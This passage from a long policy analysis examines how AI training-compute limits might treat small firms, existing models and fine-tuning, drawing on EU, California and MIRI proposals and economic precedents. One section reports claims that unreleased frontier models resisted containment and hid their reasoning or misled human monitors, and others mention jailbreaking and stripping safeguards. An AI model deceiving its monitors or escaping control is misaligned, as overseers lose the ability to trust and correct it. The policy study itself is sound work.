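Newsom's warning about small models has proved better founded than the worry about small firms. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in the month of the veto, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. Like DeepSeek-R1, it was a very capable model that a compute threshold would miss. But o1-mini came from a leading AI company, so it is poor evidence that small firms will reach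 dangerous abilities first.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, conclude that whether the law applies should depend on the company. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say lawmakers could count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

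Such a law would cover everything a company does at the frontier, including its small models. It would cover a system of hundreds of small models working in parallel, even if none of them crossed a compute threshold. It could also address the risks of combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a highly capable autonomous model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. The two might be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone.

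Some of the risks that concern them do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that a company had guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models under control. A company might also quietly abolish its internal checks against such theft or sabotage. Lawmakers could address all of these risks by imposing duties on the company, but a rule about the properties of models would miss them.

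A spending trigger also avoids some difficult questions about how to count compute. Under a compute threshold, regulators have to decide whether to count a failed run, or the compute another model used to generate training data. If models keep learning after release, regulators have to decide where training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer such questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have an incentive to exploit the definitions. A spending trigger raises its own questions of definition, such as which salaries count as spending on general-purpose AI research, but accountants have more practice with these.

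A company might try to escape the limits by dividing its research among several legal entities. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies in the industry could attempt it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-inclusion more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss many developers of dangerous models. They admit that they have no very good answer for that situation. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

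Algorithmic progress could bring that world about fairly quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $37 million after three years, even if chips did not get cheaper. A spending trigger is also harder to use in a treaty. Inspectors can look for large clusters of chips in another country, but to check research budgets they would need the accounts of its companies and government.

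### Some hard cases

A laboratory that has raised $3 billion, sells nothing, and spends $300 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer under all three state laws. Whether it would be a large one depends on its investors, because the statutes add the revenue of "affiliates", meaning anyone who controls the laboratory, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. They set no percentage of ownership at which control begins. A technology giant with a minority stake and no say over management would probably not count as an affiliate, so the laboratory would have only the lighter duties. SB 1047 and New York's original test would both have covered its model in full. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would apply only if the laboratory's yearly research spending passed $1 billion.

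California may be able to close this gap. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions so that "large" describes "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory that holds billions of dollars is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could propose counting capital or spending as well as revenue.

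If a company with $5 billion in sales moves its AI work into a new subsidiary with no income, the parent's revenue still counts. It is less clear how the revenue test applies to a joint venture in which no partner has control. The test also uses past revenue, so a start-up whose sales jump from $50 million to $2 billion in one year does not count as large until the following January. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would apply to such a company sooner if it planned to spend enough.

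Government laboratories are largely exempt from the state laws. New York and Illinois define the "person" who can be a developer as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so their laws don't cover a government laboratory, however much compute it uses. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. California's definitions don't exclude government bodies, but a laboratory with no revenue and no affiliates would never count as large. This may be tolerable in state laws written for private companies, but it would be a serious defect in a treaty, because a revenue test could exempt a military laboratory even if it trained the world's most dangerous model.

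The last case is a foreign company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A foreign conglomerate would therefore count as large, but a start-up that gives its models away might have little revenue. Even where the law applies, a state may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

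### How companies behave near a threshold

Any size threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Economists have measured this in France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. At that size a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, adopt a profit-sharing plan and file detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts, among other duties.

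In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen examined French tax records from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, a smooth curve along which larger firms become steadily rarer. In France the curve bulges just below 50 employees, drops sharply at 50, and then continues at a lower level. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

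The three economists estimated from the shape of the curve that the rules cost firms above the threshold the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. The estimate depends on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish as a firm grows, and a range of other assumptions, from plausible to extreme, gave between 0.7 and 5.9 percent. The economists put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages without having to follow the rules.

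These figures don't apply to AI, because France has a great many firms near 50 employees, whereas only a few developers train frontier models. Most of the French cost also grew with each additional worker, so the study is weak support for the argument that compliance is a fixed cost. The incentive to stay below a threshold does apply to AI, and its strength depends on what a company gives up by doing so. A developer that held its revenue at $499 million to avoid an audit would probably lose far more in sales than it saved, but stopping a training run 1 percent short of 10^26 FLOP would barely reduce the model's ability. Under the present state laws, companies are therefore more likely to bunch below the compute threshold than below the revenue threshold.

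### An exemption from a prohibition

An exemption that makes sense for reporting duties could defeat a prohibition. When a smaller frontier developer publishes no safety framework, the state loses information, but it still receives incident reports and can extend the law later. If an exempt developer trains a model that everyone else is forbidden to train, that one run may cause the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. The exemption would contradict the third premise of the case for a narrow limit, which is that nothing the limit exempts can reach the same danger by itself.

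A small-firm exemption would also do little for ordinary small firms, because a prohibition above 10^26 FLOP already doesn't affect companies that can't afford such a run. Adding a revenue test would mainly exempt companies with plenty of capital and few sales, and investors would have a strong reason to create more of them. A company that stays small under a reporting law saves the cost of compliance, but under a prohibition it would gain the right to train models that its largest competitors may not, and their best researchers might well move to it. French firms limited their growth to avoid a cost of around 2 percent of their wage bill, and the reward for staying small here would be far greater.

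Small developers would have a stronger complaint under a low ceiling, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. A run of that size takes about 2.2 million A100 hours at 40 percent of rated speed, or $4.4 million if an hour costs $2. Many start-ups could pay that, but the ceiling would stop them from catching up with incumbents that already own larger models. However, a small company's run is no safer than a large company's. If the ceiling is too strict, raising it for everyone is better than exempting companies with low revenue, because exempt companies would have no ceiling at all.

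Governments can still use company size to decide who pays for oversight. In New York, large developers fund the office that oversees them. The same arrangement could also fund inspections of small developers' permitted runs, and small developers might file simpler forms. Rules based on spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, could give the largest companies extra duties, such as protecting their training methods from theft, while the ceiling on training applied to everyone.

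## Exempting models that already exist

Even if a ceiling on training runs applies equally to every company, regulators must decide how to treat models trained before it took effect. Exempting what already exists is called grandfathering, a term from American voting laws of the Jim Crow era. States set up high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been an eligible voter, which in practice meant white citizens (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

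### Three forms of exemption

A permanent exemption frees an existing product from a new rule for as long as its design stays the same. The EU's AI Act does this for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), such a system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that a company that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling identical units without any new duties.

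The AI Act gives providers of existing general-purpose models extra time to comply. Those whose models reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, while the duties applied to later models at once. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by a year or more, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models unchanged. The provider of a model released in July 2025 therefore has eight months left to comply, whereas the provider of one released a month later has risked fines since August 2026.

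Even after the deadline, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn data, if this is impossible or if information about the training data is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps.

The third form, used in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, lets people keep using a model but forbids anyone to train it much further. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Data centres under inspection could keep running those models, but any further training of a model created before the agreement would fall under the lower ceiling for post-training, 10^23 FLOP. The owner of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore add at most a thousandth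 of that in any one run.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a ceiling below the current maximum. That treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, but Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't require anyone to scrap existing models. Miotti's draft is closer to the naval treaty because it bans possessing and using systems above the upper threshold.

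### Why drafters spare existing models

The most obvious reason to exempt existing models is that people rely on them. A hospital or software firm that has built its work around a model can't replace it quickly. Withdrawing all the large models now in use would also give up the economic value that a narrow limit is meant to preserve.

Open-weight models also cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using the copies they already have, but feasible to prevent large modifications, which take a lot of computing.

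Existing models also have a track record. When millions of people have used a model for a year, they have tried far more things than any test before release could cover. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do with much more computing per task.

Finally, an exemption reduces uncertainty for investors, as Bialek and colleagues note about rules that treat old and new plants differently. A company that knows it can keep what it builds under today's rules will invest more readily. For AI, that may be a drawback, since the company might invest in the kind of model that governments are about to prohibit.

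### Whether existing models are safe

The case for an exemption is much weaker if a dangerous model already exists. Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on the performance of 2025 models and the algorithms of that time. They concede that controls on training are not enough once a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone. They think the same is true of a model that could automate much of AI development, because it could help find more efficient algorithms faster and so compensate for limits on hardware. But their draft exempts any model that exists when the agreement takes effect, so each year of negotiation means that newer and stronger models are exempt.

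By late 2026 it was doubtful that every model in that stock was safe. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The article also reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and that some of the most advanced models have hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a misleading version of it.

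The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some evidence of what such models can do is also public. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased models.

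The reasons for exempting public models mostly don't apply to internal ones. No hospital depends on internal models, and if the company's security has held, all the copies are on machines it controls, so a government could order the company to lock them away or delete them. Their risks are also less well known, because few people have used them, and tests of a model that hides its reasoning are harder to trust.

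MIRI's draft would nevertheless exempt them, because its definition depends on when a model was created, not on whether it was released. The draft's research restrictions would forbid a company from using an internal model to develop more capable AI. But to enforce this, inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted use of the same model on the same chips, which is the kind of invasive control MIRI hoped to avoid.

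If Mills's sources are right, an exemption for all existing models would cover the most dangerous models in the world, contrary to the third premise. Governments could exempt only models that were already public, and require internal ones to pass an evaluation before anyone uses them further. This would affect everyday users very little at present. It would affect them more if the companies kept their strongest models in-house and sold outsiders products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics, an idea that Mills describes. Customers would then come to rely on models that the companies had never released.

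Inspectors could also never be certain that a company had deleted every copy of a model, because even one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. They would be more likely to notice if the company were running the model on thousands of chips.

### Hard cases at the cut-off date

MIRI's draft would exempt a finished but unreleased model because it already exists, but the EU's extra two years apply only to models already on the market. The European Commission told providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained, or were still training, a model with systemic risk that they planned to release after that date.

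If a prohibition exempted models released before a certain date, a company with a finished model would have an incentive to release it by then, perhaps before completing the safety tests. If the company published the weights, nobody could undo the release. Governments could avoid this incentive by choosing a date in the past, such as the day before they announced negotiations.

Suppose a developer is halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP when MIRI's agreement takes effect. The run has to stop because it is far above the ceiling. The draft's definitions don't settle whether the half-trained network counts as an existing AI. If it does, the developer may keep using it and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP in a run, or 0.2 percent of the 5 × 10^25 already used. A model's errors shrink only slowly as training compute grows, so the half-trained network might already have most of the planned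 model's abilities.

Developers also save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, while a model is training. The Commission regards all the stages that follow from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a checkpoint has the same status as the model on sale. Under a prohibition, a checkpoint's age would be hard to prove, because anyone can change the date on a file. Governments could ask developers to register a cryptographic hash of every version they want to exempt, and treat any unregistered version as new. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Inspectors could later check a model against the register, so developers would not have to hand over the weights in advance.

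The last case is an update sold under an old name. The Commission's guidelines classify it as new or existing based on whether the provider has done a new large pre-training run, regardless of the name. A company could therefore take a model it released in July 2025, train it extensively with reinforcement learning, sell the result in late 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's preliminary guidelines of April 2025 were stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That was a third of the compute at which the Commission then proposed to presume a model was general-purpose. The final guidelines dropped this test. MIRI's draft does count the added compute, which suits a training limit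 better because further training can make an old model considerably more capable.

### The rush before the date and the advantage after it

Any cut-off date known in advance gives developers a reason to finish training before it, and the reason is stronger when they gain more by doing so. Developers who met the EU's date got two extra years to complete documentation and risk assessments, which may not be worth rushing for. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025, three days too late to qualify. One release is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a modest benefit causes little rushing.

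A prohibition that exempts existing models gives developers a reason to finish large models before the cut-off date, because those models could earn money for years and would be illegal if finished a day late. At the recent growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, a year's notice alone would let the largest exempt model use 4.5 times as much compute. A developer that normally used 40 percent of its compute for training could also train with 2.5 times as much by stopping all other work, for a combined increase of about elevenfold. No company is likely to go that far, because it would have to stop serving its customers. But even a partial shift would produce larger models than if the negotiations had never begun, and developers would train them in a hurry. Freezing new large runs during the talks would help, as would setting the cut-off date in the past.

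After the cutoff date, the exemption protects companies that already own large models from new competitors. Under MIRI's ceiling, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used a hundred times the compute allowed to any newcomer, and its owner could charge more because of the lack of competition. Open-weight models would reduce this effect, because anyone with enough chips can offer them to customers. The owner would also have less reason to replace the old model with a safer one, since the replacement would have to stay under the ceiling.

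### Evidence from American power plants

Economists have measured how an exemption in the US Clean Air Act protects old equipment. In 1977 Congress introduced the New Source Review programme, which required large new coal boilers at power plants to remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise release. In effect, each new boiler needed a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. Bialek and colleagues cite government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

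Lawmakers assumed that the exemption would fade away as owners retired their old boilers at about 30 years of age. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) calls this the "old plant effect". Strict rules make a new plant more expensive and leave the old one cheap to run, so the owner keeps the old one. By 2012, almost 40 percent of American coal capacity was more than 40 years old, and close to 20 percent was more than 50.

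The boilers' age doesn't prove that the exemption kept them running, because coal boilers may last longer than Congress expected. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 paper, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) used a new dataset of state sulphur rules to estimate the exemption's effect. They found that it reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. This implies a yearly chance of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. At those rates, about 85 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after ten years, compared with 66 without the exemption.

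The exemption also led owners to run each boiler for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13 percent of the hours in a year. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the additional sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This figure is less reliable than the estimated effect on retirement because it depends heavily on the method. Their 2022 working paper had estimated damages of $65 billion for 1998 alone.

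These estimates concern the protection of incumbents and don't show whether utilities rushed to build before a deadline. But utilities could avoid an earlier Clean Air Act standard, from 1970, by starting construction in time, because it covered large boilers begun after 1971. An AI law that exempted every training run already under way would give developers the same opportunity, and starting a training run is much quicker than starting a power plant.

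The 2022 paper also found that the exemption had a weaker effect in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. Owners there gained less by keeping an old boiler. Governments could similarly let people keep using exempt AI models but require the models' owners to evaluate them, protect the weights from theft and report incidents. These requirements would make the exemption less valuable to owners.

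Keeping old power plants running was harmful because new boilers were cleaner. The analogy with a training limit fails here, because supporters of the limit believe that new, larger models are more dangerous than old ones and want people to stay with the old ones. The Clean Air Act is a better guide to laws like the EU's, under which new models come with safety work that older ones may lack.

A boiler can burn only so much coal, and its pollution does damage gradually. An AI model's owner can run copies of it on as many chips as the company can get, and a single catastrophe could be irreversible. Model weights also don't wear out as boilers do. Most AI models drop out of use within a few years because better ones replace them, and many of the models the EU gave extra time will probably have few users left by August 2027. A ban on larger models would slow or stop this replacement, so exempt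 models might stay in use for as long as the ban lasted.

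## Exempting fine-tuning

A company that keeps using an existing model will often want to adapt it. A law firm might train it on past contracts, or a hospital on its discharge letters. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it is technically a training run, and a limit that covered every training run would forbid it.

Most businesses would notice a ban on fine-tuning sooner than any other part of a training limit. Hardly any of them pre-train models, but according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), AI developers' business customers typically do the fine-tuning. The developer keeps the weights secret and charges the customer both for the fine-tuning and for using the resulting model. The paper also cites a forecast that 90 percent of companies will have deployed at least one fine-tuned language model by 2030.

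### The same computation at different scales

Fine-tuning is hard to define in law because adapting a model to a company's documents and making it much more capable are the same kind of computation. Both involve running examples through the model and adjusting its weights. The data and the amount of compute differ, but an inspector watching the chips would see the same operations.

The difference in compute can be very large, however. Suppose a company has documents amounting to 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 books, and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them three times over. By the rule of thumb this takes

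6 × (70 × 10^9) × 3 × (100 × 10^6) = 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

which is about 12 days' work for one Nvidia A100 chip at 40 percent of its rated speed. With a model of a trillion parameters, the same job would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Lawmakers could also sort modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats some changes as insubstantial, such as standing instructions, access to a document store and fine-tuning with minor adjustments. Substantial changes would include larger fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards. One advantage of the proposal is that it covers jailbreaking even though this can take very little compute. But it draws no clear line between minor and larger fine-tuning, and a shop that used a little reinforcement learning to make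 its chatbot more polite would have made a substantial change.

### Three places to draw the line

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission proposed a test in its guidelines of July 2025. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

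If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the compute threshold for the model's class, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the fallback limit is fifty times lower than a third of the actual compute, so the company has good reason to ask the developer for the real figure.

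The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more compute when the model has more parameters. A company reaches the threshold when it trains on roughly a third as much text as the original developer did. For Apertus that would be 5 trillion tokens, far more than any ordinary company's documents contain.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing risk. Below the threshold for becoming a provider, responsibility is less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible for the model's documentation, even though the Act doesn't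 require modifiers to tell that provider anything. The law firm advises providers to require modifiers by contract to report their changes.

The one-third test does not apply to a developer's own later training, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's life. This makes sense in a law that imposes duties, because the developer already has them. In a prohibition, the same exception would let the owner of an exempt model train it without limit. It can also be hard to tell whose training it is when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. The Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

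The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed, had the same compute test but no cost test. The cost test would have made little difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations take about 67 million A100 chip-hours at 40 percent of rated speed, which costs more than $10 million unless a chip-hour costs less than 15 cents.

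Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that "derivatives" of its model did not pose unreasonable risks. But read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The bill might therefore not have covered a copy that someone had cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards at all.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid anyone from doing a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would need inspectors' approval. Their definition of training covers every process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning, but not prompting.

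The table compares the three thresholds for models of different sizes. SB 1047's fine-tuning test would have applied only to models the bill already covered, meaning those originally trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | EU, one third | SB 1047 | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 × 10^24 (Apertus) | 2.2 × 10^24 | no test | 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no test | 10^23 |
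| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold is about 33 times MIRI's ceiling. For one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is about 3,300 times the ceiling, and a company could stay below the threshold while using as much compute as 33 complete training runs of 10^25 FLOP. The difference in purpose helps explain the gap, since the EU's threshold determines who has to assess and document a model, whereas MIRI's ceiling limits whether anyone may train it.

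### How large post-training has become

When the Commission published its guidelines, it thought few modifications would use more than a third of the original model's training compute, but it expected the number to grow. The same month, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 and reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If another company had done that reinforcement learning on xAI's model, it would have used about three times the EU's threshold.

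Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve models, partly because a model may have to produce a very long attempt to learn only whether it succeeded. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes the same difficulty in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Its model's attempts at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little indication of which decision was wrong.

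Cursor's engineers found a partial remedy. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, they insert a hint at that point listing the tools that do. They then train the model to behave without the hint as it does with it.

Inefficient fine-tuning makes a training limit easier to enforce, because a developer who needs a great deal of compute for a modest gain is easier to catch. Better methods would make detection harder, and Scher and colleagues list an innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning compute among the major risks to their agreement.

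Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that a company can already do extensive further training on someone else's model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It continued pre-training on a large body of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks resembling its customers' work. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model went into the base model.

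By that figure, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the original model's, and nine times the amount at which the EU treats a company as a new provider. The figure is rough, and Robinson gave it after users had found traces of Kimi in the product, which gave Cursor a strong reason to stress its own contribution.

The training almost certainly exceeded MIRI's ceiling as well. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Even if Moonshot had trained it on only 1 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the number used for Apertus, the base model would have taken 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Cursor's share would have been 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

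On Cursor's own benchmark of programming tasks, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2, close to the 63.9 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7 percent. The first result deserves some caution because Cursor designed both the training and the benchmark around the same kind of work.

Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If they are right, pre-training largely determines what an exempt model can ever do, and exempting post-training is fairly safe. Researchers can test this by letting the model try each task several times and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cursor found that this score rose during training along with the average score, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems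 it could not solve before.

This is one company's result in one field, and programming is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. It is still evidence against exempting post-training of any size, because the third premise is that nothing the limit exempts can reach the same danger by itself. But Cursor's plans support the first premise, that the danger comes from training new and more capable models. The company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and expects a major leap in ability.

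### Training in instalments

A company could try to stay below any of these thresholds by dividing its training into several rounds. Three rounds that each used 30 percent of a model's original compute would total 90 percent, although each round would be below the EU's threshold. Orrick points out that the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications count together. It advises companies to keep a running total, because other parts of the Act refer to cumulative compute.

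When the Commission assesses whether a model carries systemic risk, it adds up all the training compute, including what was used to train any existing weights that a developer reuses or merges. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. But the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider under the one-third test, and it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

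Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide how much compute a modification used. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. If that means only the learning step, about 60 percent of the operations count, so a modification that used 40 percent of the original compute would count as about 24 percent and fall below the threshold.

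MIRI's ceiling applies to each run, but the draft's definition of a training run doesn't make clear when consecutive rounds count as one. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of large rounds, but they would not see the small ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside inspected facilities, would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Ten rounds just below that threshold would add up to almost 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

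Regulators could close this gap by counting all the training that has gone into a model's weights since a fixed date, whoever did it. They would have to decide how to treat separate branches of the same model. For example, Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the original Kimi K2.5 rather than from Composer 2, so the training for the two products did not accumulate in the same weights. A cumulative rule would also make a small company that downloads a modified model rely on strangers' records of how much training the model had already received.

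Inspectors would find reinforcement learning harder to spot than pre-training. When Cursor trained its model this way, the model attempted tasks in data centres in the United States and Europe. These data centres received updated weights through ordinary cloud storage, a few gigabytes at a time, and needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Such a data centre only runs the model, much as it would for customers, so inspectors would have to find the cluster that updates the weights.

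### Where ordinary adaptation ends

MIRI's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP best separates ordinary adaptation from frontier development. The company with 100 million tokens of documents would use about 1/800 of that to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, and about 1/55 for a trillion-parameter one. The company could train on far more text, or retrain every month, and still stay well below the ceiling.

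The EU's one-third threshold would spare the same company, but it allows larger modifications to larger models, which are the ones that most worry supporters of a limit. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations has a similar weakness, since most existing models took less than that to train. A prohibition needs a fixed ceiling on the total computation used across successive rounds of fine-tuning, and that ceiling must also apply to the original developer.

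Such a ceiling would still restrict some developers who are far from the frontier. The further training behind Apertus 1.5 used about a fifth as much electricity as the original pre-training. If compute was proportional to electricity, the further training took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or fifteen times MIRI's ceiling. Even a ceiling ten times higher would have stopped this project, which was run by public institutions. The draft's exception for specialised runs might cover updates to public models. Companies like Cursor, whose business is improving other developers' models, would bear most of the burden.

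The ceiling would also have to fall as training methods improve, leaving less room for ordinary companies. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the ceiling would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP after four years. That is still nine times what the company needs for its 70-billion-parameter model, but less than it needs for the trillion-parameter one.

### What a test of ability would add

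Regulators could supplement a compute threshold by measuring what the model can do after fine-tuning. This would let them allow a large but harmless run, such as one that teaches a model more languages, and stop a smaller one that makes a model much better at hacking. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training.

That objection is weaker for fine-tuning than for pre-training, because the developer starts from a model that people can already test. The developer can also test the model at intervals during training and stop if its abilities rise too far. Cursor evaluated its model repeatedly while training Composer 2, so the practice would not be new to companies that post-train on this scale.

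The main difficulty is measuring reliably how much fine-tuning improves a model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent when Cursor tested it with its own software, whereas Moonshot had reported 73.0. Composer 2, which Cursor made by training Kimi K2.5 further, scored 73.7. Cursor's training therefore raised the score by either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which figure is used for the base model. A regulator would have to prescribe the software and instructions for each test, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

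Companies also retrain their models regularly, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that tests of one version do not describe the next. It proposes testing the recipe, meaning the procedure that produces each version, and stating in advance how often its runs will fail to meet the required standard. For the recipes in the paper, a full audit took minutes to hours of compute, and access to the recipe was a bigger obstacle than the cost of the chips. A company that retrained its model every month could then have its recipe audited once instead of submitting twelve models a year.

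Tests for dangerous abilities are likely to cost more because they need specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If every company had to pay for these tests before fine-tuning a model on its own documents, the exemption would be worth little. Regulators could require the tests only above 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. That is about eighty times what the company with the 70-billion-parameter model would use. This rule would miss people who cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but so would any limit on large training runs.

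## Exempting inference, and what extra computation at answer time can do

A company can also get better results from a model without training it by using more compute on each task, which is called inference-time scaling. A narrow training limit exempts inference because running a model doesn't change its weights, and because most people and companies that use AI only run models. The exemption is safe only if the third premise holds for inference, meaning that extra inference can't make a permitted model as dangerous as the models the limit forbids.

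### How extra compute improves an answer

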